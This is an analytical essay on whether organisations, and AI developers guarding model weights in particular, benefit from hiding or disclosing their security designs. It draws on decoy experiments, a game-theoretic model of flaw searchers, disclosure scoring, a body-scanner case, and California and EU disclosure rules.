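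Only 11 of the participants who knew about possible deception tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of those who did not know. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that the informed participants made less progress. But the warning may also have made them more careful, in which case disclosure had a drawback that does not appear in the other measures.

A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect. Some participants in that group still blamed the imaginary deception for their failures, and one complained that it had led them down "rabbit holes" for most of the day. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the simulated network was too tidy, and that a bluff might work better on a real one, where odd faults are common. So far, the evidence supports announcing real decoys but not bluffing about them.

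The experiment also had limits that matter for an AI developer. Over half of the participants said that their usual jobs took a week or more, so a spy with months to spend might identify more decoys than they did in a day. The participants risked nothing by setting off an alarm, while a real intruder might be more cautious. The researchers also made many comparisons and left out the nonsignificant ones for lack of space, so a few of the significant differences may be due to chance. But the decoys were simple, and commercial ones that let an attacker seem to succeed should be harder to recognize. In another controlled experiment, reported in *The Moonraker Study* by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, deception on individual machines prevented participants from completing a data theft.

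What has to stay secret is which machines are decoys. Suppose that an intruder knows that 50 of a network's 100 machines are fake and picks five of them at random. The chance of missing every decoy is

(50/100) × (49/99) × (48/98) × (47/97) × (46/96) ≈ 2.8%.

The list of decoys is fairly close to a key, because the company can replace it by creating new decoys and removing old ones. But ordinary work may reveal it. An engineer who uses the real servers every day knows their names and has no reason to touch the others, so decoys spread around the network are better at catching outsiders than insiders. To catch an engineer who steals, the company needs decoys among things engineers are tempted to take, such as a folder of fake research results, and it has to keep the list of those decoys secret from them.

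## Whether outside scrutiny can improve one organization's defenses

No outsider could improve a company's list of decoys, so the company loses nothing by hiding it. Hiding its other defenses does harm if outsiders would otherwise have found flaws in them. The publication rule rests on the assumption that outsiders will look for flaws, and that the company will hear about a flaw and repair it before an attacker uses it. This is reasonable for a cipher such as the Advanced Encryption Standard, which cryptographers around the world had reason to study. Far fewer people are interested in one company's badge checks and network rules, and many of them want to break in.

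### Good and bad searchers

In October 2026, Park and Park published the first game-theoretic model of the argument for openness. In their model, people search systems for flaws. Good searchers report a flaw so that the owner can fix it, while bad ones exploit or sell it. Examining an open system is free, but a closed one costs *k*, because the searcher must first work out how it is built or must risk a lawsuit. Whoever finds a flaw first wins the system, and more skilled searchers have a better chance.

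Bad searchers usually gain more from winning. Park and Park base this on earlier research with hackers, one of whom described the money offered for a flaw as "life-changing". Hackers who report flaws mostly get a better reputation or a modest payment. The same person can change sides. One hacker who now reports flaws admitted that 10 or 15 years earlier they would have taken every dollar they could get. The model can include such people by treating anyone who would sell a flaw as a bad searcher.

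Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a bad searcher and 2 to a good one, and that examining the closed system costs 3. Good searchers never examine the closed system, because even one who was certain to win would end up with 2 − 3 = −1. A bad searcher who is the only one examining it gains 10 − 3 = 7. Anyone who finds a flaw in the closed system will therefore be a bad searcher.

How often this happens depends on the number of searchers. Let them be equally skilled, and let their number follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 100, of whom 20 are bad. Bad searchers will enter the closed system until it is no more attractive than the crowded open one. If *m* of them enter on average, this happens when

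10 × (1 − e⁻ᵐ)/*m* − 3 ≈ 10/(100 − *m*),

where the left side is what a bad searcher can expect from the closed system and the right side is what they can expect from the open one. The solution is *m* ≈ 3.1. The chance that a bad searcher wins the closed system is then 1 − e⁻³·¹ ≈ 95%. About 17 of the 97 searchers in the open system are bad, so the chance that one of them wins it is only about 17%.

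Hiding a system can work better when there are few searchers. Suppose there are only two, each with an 80% chance of being bad, and the other numbers stay the same. In equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing plans, a bad searcher examines the closed system a quarter of the time. The closed system is safer because there is a 64% chance that nobody examines it, which leaves a 36% chance that a bad searcher wins it, compared with 72% for the open system.

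### The theorem and its conditions

Park and Park's main theorems allow rewards to vary from person to person. Write *H*_B(*z*) for the share of bad searchers whose motivation is at most *z*, and *H*_G(*z*) for the same share of good ones. Park and Park assume that

*H*_B(*z*) < *H*_G(*z*) for every *z* > 0,

so bad searchers are more motivated on the whole, though some good searchers may care more than some bad ones. Skill has the same distribution in both groups.

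In the model, if the expected number of searchers is large enough, a good searcher is provably more likely to win the open system than the closed one. A bad searcher is more likely to win the closed system, provided also that a larger share of bad searchers than good ones are very highly motivated. These results hold in every equilibrium and extend to any number of open and closed systems.

The number of searchers needed can be small. Park and Park calculated upper limits on that number when 20% of searchers are bad. If bad searchers are on average twice as motivated as good ones, 28 searchers are enough in all their examples, and six are enough in one. If average motivation is nearly equal, the limit ranges from 15 to 4,303, depending on the cost of examining the closed system and how much skill matters.

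The result also requires that at least some good searchers can examine the open system without effort, as when people come across a flaw by accident. If searching takes everyone even a little effort, the result may fail when the number of searchers becomes very large, because only the most motivated people will then search any system. Park and Park still expect openness to help with a realistic number of searchers, but they have not proved this.

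### A network that outsiders may not probe

The condition on rewards clearly holds for an AI developer's private network. A state that uses a flaw to steal the model weights gets a model without paying to train it, while a researcher who reports the same flaw might get a payment and some recognition. It is harder to judge how many people will search for flaws. A famous developer may attract many searchers, but a small, little-known company may attract none.

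Free examination is the condition most likely to fail, and publishing the design does not fix this. Breaking into a company's network without permission is a crime in most countries, however much the company has published. The law deters good searchers much more than bad ones, so publication alone could make the search easier for bad searchers while the law still keeps good ones away. In the example with 100 searchers, suppose that publishing the closed system's design reduced the effort required of bad searchers from 3 to 0 but the law still kept good ones out. All 20 bad searchers would then examine it instead of about three, and one of them would almost certainly win.

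Park and Park avoid this problem by defining openness broadly. An open system's owner may pledge not to sue good-faith researchers, or may pay them for their findings. A company can do both without publishing its design. Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems under a program of this kind without needing a published network map. Permission to search was more useful in that case than documentation would have been.

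A company can also hire people to search, which the model leaves out. Suppose that three testers, each as skilled as an attacker, are certain to examine the closed system. A bad searcher who joins them has a one in four chance of winning and can expect

10/4 − 3 = −0.5,

so no bad searcher will enter. In this example, a closed system with three hired testers is safer than an open one. But the deterrent depends on how much the attacker wants to win. If winning were worth 1,000 to a state, the company would need 333 testers to keep it away, and the state might also have better searchers.

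The model ends when someone finds a flaw, so it omits how long the owner takes to repair it. Park and Park point out that AI tools have made finding flaws faster and easier for more people, while human developers struggle to check and repair everything the tools find. They think this could strengthen the case for openness, since good searchers may lose interest if nobody acts on their reports, and closed systems would lose those searchers first. But a company with a long list of unrepaired flaws has little use for more reports and would benefit more from hiring engineers to make the repairs.

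### Pavlovic's case for obscurity

In his 2011 paper, Pavlovic disputed Kerckhoffs's principle itself. Shannon had assumed an enemy with unlimited computing power. Diffie and the cryptographer Martin Hellman later assumed a more realistic enemy with limited computing power, and modern cryptography grew out of that change. Pavlovic objected that cryptographers still gave the enemy unlimited ingenuity by assuming that an attacker will find any existing method of breaking a system, when real attackers may fail to think of it.

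Pavlovic also argued that attackers have a natural advantage only while they are outside the system, when defenders must block every route and an attacker needs only one. Once inside, an intruder has to hide every trace, and the defenders gain the advantage because they need to notice only one. He thought that security models exaggerated the attackers' advantage by allowing them to study the system without allowing defenders to study them.

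He illustrated this with a game in which two players have equal forces and territories with borders of equal length. A player can see the opponent's next move only at points that lie between parts of the player's own territory. A defender with a compact, round fortress learns where the attacker has pushed only after the border has moved, while an attacker whose territory bends around the fortress can see the defender's moves in advance. The defender's mistake is to wait behind the wall without learning about the attacker.

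Pavlovic's game has no helpful outsiders, so it describes a private network better than a model full of good searchers does. But his argument mainly supports hiding defenses that change as the defender learns, such as monitoring and decoys. It gives less support to hiding a floor plan or an approval rule that stays the same for years, because even an attacker of limited ingenuity has time to work it out. Pavlovic wrote that "every key has a lifetime, and in a sense, every system too." The AI tools that Park and Park describe also weaken his premise, because attackers can now use them to find methods they would not have thought of themselves.

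### Johnston's index for physical flaws

Someone who finds a flaw must also decide whom to tell. Johnston, in *A Model for How to Disclose Physical Security Vulnerabilities*, offered a scoring system for flaws in equipment and procedures such as locks, seals and background checks. The user gives points for 18 factors and divides the total by the maximum of 2,800. The higher the percentage, the wider the recommended audience.

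| Score | Recommended audience |
|---|---|
| Below 12% | Nobody |
| 12–33% | The people responsible, in private |
| 34–59% | Security professionals, through trade journals and meetings |
| 60% or more | The public |

Within the last two bands, a higher score also justifies giving more detail. The score depends most on how small the risk is and how little the defenders understand their own security, each worth up to 300 points. A flaw also scores more if the defenders rely heavily on secrecy, if they have a large security staff who would probably leak it anyway, or if nobody knows who the attackers are. This last condition includes unknown insiders, since a company cannot keep information from people it has not identified.

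Johnston tried the index on five examples. In one, a fictional university keeps a goat as its mascot, and a subtle flaw makes it easy for rival fans to kidnap it. This scores 810 points, or 29%, so whoever finds the flaw should tell only the students and staff who look after the goat. In another, a respected company that many organizations hire for background checks has done poor work and may have faked some of its data. This scores 1,421 points, or 51%, which justifies giving security professionals full details and probably naming the company.

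One difference between the two cases is the number of organizations at risk. That factor gives 0 points if a flaw affects one organization and 200 if it affects more than about 200, a difference of

200 / 2,800 ≈ 7 percentage points.

If the goat's flaw affected hundreds of universities, its score would rise from 29% to 36%, and the recommended audience would change from the goat's keepers to security professionals in general. If only one organization used the background-check company, the score would fall from 51% to 44%. In that case, the finder should still tell security professionals but leave out some details.

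Seven percentage points seem too little weight to give the number of organizations a flaw affects when a company is deciding whether to publish its own flaws. A flaw that affects only one organization could in theory still score 2,600 of the 2,800 points, or 93%, which would call for publishing enough detail for others to carry out the attack. Yet Johnston wrote that public disclosure is probably unwise when a flaw is unique to a single small organization. He also gave reasons not to decide on this factor alone. For example, publicity about an ice cream shop that leaves its back door unlocked might remind other businesses to lock theirs, and might also push the shop's owner to act. The first benefit goes to other businesses, while the shop bears the risk of burglary.

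Johnston called the index a preliminary attempt and warned that "quantified ambiguity is still ambiguity." He chose the weights by judgment, and his only test was that the results for the five examples seemed sensible to him. The index also scores flaws rather than designs. A company deciding whether to publish its access rules does not yet know which flaws readers would find, so it cannot score how obvious they are or how much they would cost to repair.

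The cost and speed of repairs matter especially for physical defenses. A software company can send its customers a repair over the internet, but a lock may pass through several dealers, so its maker may not know who uses it. Replacing the lock can be slow and expensive. Johnston adds that security managers often ignore vague warnings, and that organizations may treat a repair as an admission of past negligence. A detailed warning is more likely to persuade them, but it is more useful to attackers during the months before the repair.

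A single organization avoids the problem of dealers, since anyone who finds a flaw in its building knows whom to tell. The organization may still need months to replace a door system or move a server room. During that time, the finder can fully demonstrate the flaw to the owner in private. This gives managers the detail Johnston thought they needed without giving it to burglars.

### An airport scanner examined late

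US airports screened passengers from 2009 to 2013 with the Rapiscan Secure 1000, an X-ray machine designed to detect objects under people's clothes. Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues published the first independent evaluation of its security, *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner*, in 2014. They had bought a government-surplus machine on eBay and tested it in their own laboratory, according to *Security Analysis of a Full-Body X-Ray Scanner*, CCC's summary of a talk they gave.

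Researchers hid guns and imitation plastic explosives from a backscatter X-ray scanner. They also altered its software to show the operator an "all-clear" image of a person carrying contraband (Patringenaru, 2014, *Researchers Find Security Flaws in Backscatter X-ray Scanners*). They concluded that the machine gave only "weak protection against adaptive adversaries", meaning attackers who study a defense and adjust to it. According to Computerworld, airports had already stopped using the scanner by then, but courthouses and prisons still had it.

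Independent researchers might have found these flaws before 2009 if the manufacturer or the government had lent them a machine. Keeping the scanner from researchers also gave limited protection against determined attackers, who could look for a surplus machine as Mowery and colleagues did. The study does not show that anyone exploited the flaws while the scanners were in airports, so we cannot use it to estimate how much harm the delay caused.

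A company that buys badge readers, cameras or detectors can learn from this case by asking the seller for the results of independent tests, or by giving one device to its own testers before it installs hundreds. Outsiders can buy the same device and test it, but they can examine how the company's whole network and building work together only if the company gives them access.

### Testers, auditors, governments and the public

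A company can share details of its defenses with some people and not others. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes the opposite of obscurity as "security by transparency", and presents it as a way of reasoning about what to disclose to whom, not as a duty to disclose every detail. The paper is mainly about how much AI companies should reveal about their models, but it draws its advice from decades of practice in computer security. Sunoo Park also co-authored the game model.

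Outside scrutiny already separates audiences. When researchers find a flaw in a product, they usually tell its maker first and publish only after giving the maker time to fix it. Companies hire outside auditors and often promise in advance to publish the auditors' report. Many also pay people who report flaws, though Hall and colleagues report that the terms of some of these programs still forbid the research they are supposed to encourage. The table compares the audiences for one company's security design.

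| Audience | What it needs to see | What it can contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired testers | The working defenses, with permission to attack them | Flaws in the actual network, building and procedures | The company chooses what they may attack |
| Auditors | Rules, records and test results | Evidence of whether the company follows its design | The company usually pays them |
| Government | Confidential reports, or an inspection | Knowledge of attackers and the power to demand repairs | It may collect many companies' weaknesses in one place |
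| The public | The general design | Comparisons between companies, and pressure to improve | It cannot test a private network |

Hired testers come closest to Park and Park's good searchers, because they can examine the closed system and the company pays for their time. They can also prove that a flaw matters by exploiting it. Hall and colleagues give the example of organizations that published personal data with the names removed. Experts had questioned this practice for years, but organizations took the risk more seriously only after researchers identified people in the data. Similarly, a tester who carries a disk out of the building is more convincing than a reviewer who warns that someone could do so.

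Each additional reviewer brings a smaller benefit. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw and a 1% chance of leaking the design, all independently.

| Reviewers | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Chance that someone leaks the design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 5% |
| 10 | 97% | 10% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 39% |

Going from five reviewers to ten is probably worthwhile, but the next 40 add little except the risk of a leak. A company whose defenses rely on keys, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, can accept that risk, but even ten reviewers may be too many if the design includes the approvers' names or a list of unrepaired faults. Reviewers who trained together are also likely to miss the same things, so ten people from several firms may find more faults than 50 from one firm.

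Auditors and testers do different work. An auditor can confirm that a second person approved every transfer of the model weights last year, as the rules require, but a tester may find that this person would have approved anything. A company that hires only auditors could therefore have poor security despite its excellent records.

A government may know things about attackers that the company does not, such as the methods a foreign spy agency has recently used. But it has to protect the reports it collects. The theft of background files from the US Office of Personnel Management exposed people the government had promised to protect, and a file of every AI developer's weaknesses would be at least as attractive to a spy.

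The public contributes least to finding flaws in a private network, but Hall and colleagues give another reason to inform people. They have little choice about relying on banks, payroll systems and, increasingly, AI. Most could not evaluate a security design even if they read it, but outside experts can compare companies on their behalf. The template is usually enough for that comparison. An expert who reads that one developer limits outgoing data can ask why a competitor does not, without knowing the limit or the exceptions.

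Some details lose their value when people know them. Hall and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, a rule from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that disclosing the measures an AI system uses can therefore make the system less useful, and say they know of no good parallel in security research. Alarm thresholds and the secret profile of airline passengers seem to be close parallels, since attackers can stay below a threshold or send someone the profile doesn't flag. A company has good reason to show these to testers and withhold them from the public.

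### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish part of their approach to security. Its strictest rules apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

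The company may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is more informative than an unexplained redaction, though a company may write only that it removed a passage to protect its cybersecurity.

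Developers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code or in other ways, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on August 2, 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's safety and security commitments. Developers publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary for assessing or reducing serious risks. They may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but they give the EU's AI Office fuller versions. The code calls for a "high-level description" of the measures a developer has taken or plans to take, according to an outline by METR (2025), an organization that evaluates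 AI models.

Both sets of rules therefore let a developer publish a general description of its security and withhold the specifics. An outsider who reads the description will seldom find a flaw in the network itself, but may notice that it barely covers a threat, such as insiders. Publication also helps people hold the company to its own rules. SB 53 forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, so an employee who knows that the company ignores a published rule can point to a possible violation.

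California's government receives more information than the public does, but it does not receive a description of the developer's network. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public cannot obtain the summaries under the state's public records law. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a theft by a spy agency that keeps the model for its own use.

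In September 2026, California's governor signed laws creating a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems and models, and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The governor's office called them the first US standards for independent AI audits, CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. Independent auditors could examine confidential details that a company rightly keeps from the public. But to judge how well a developer protects its model weights, they would have to examine its building, network and help desk as well as the model, and hire testers who have permission to break in.
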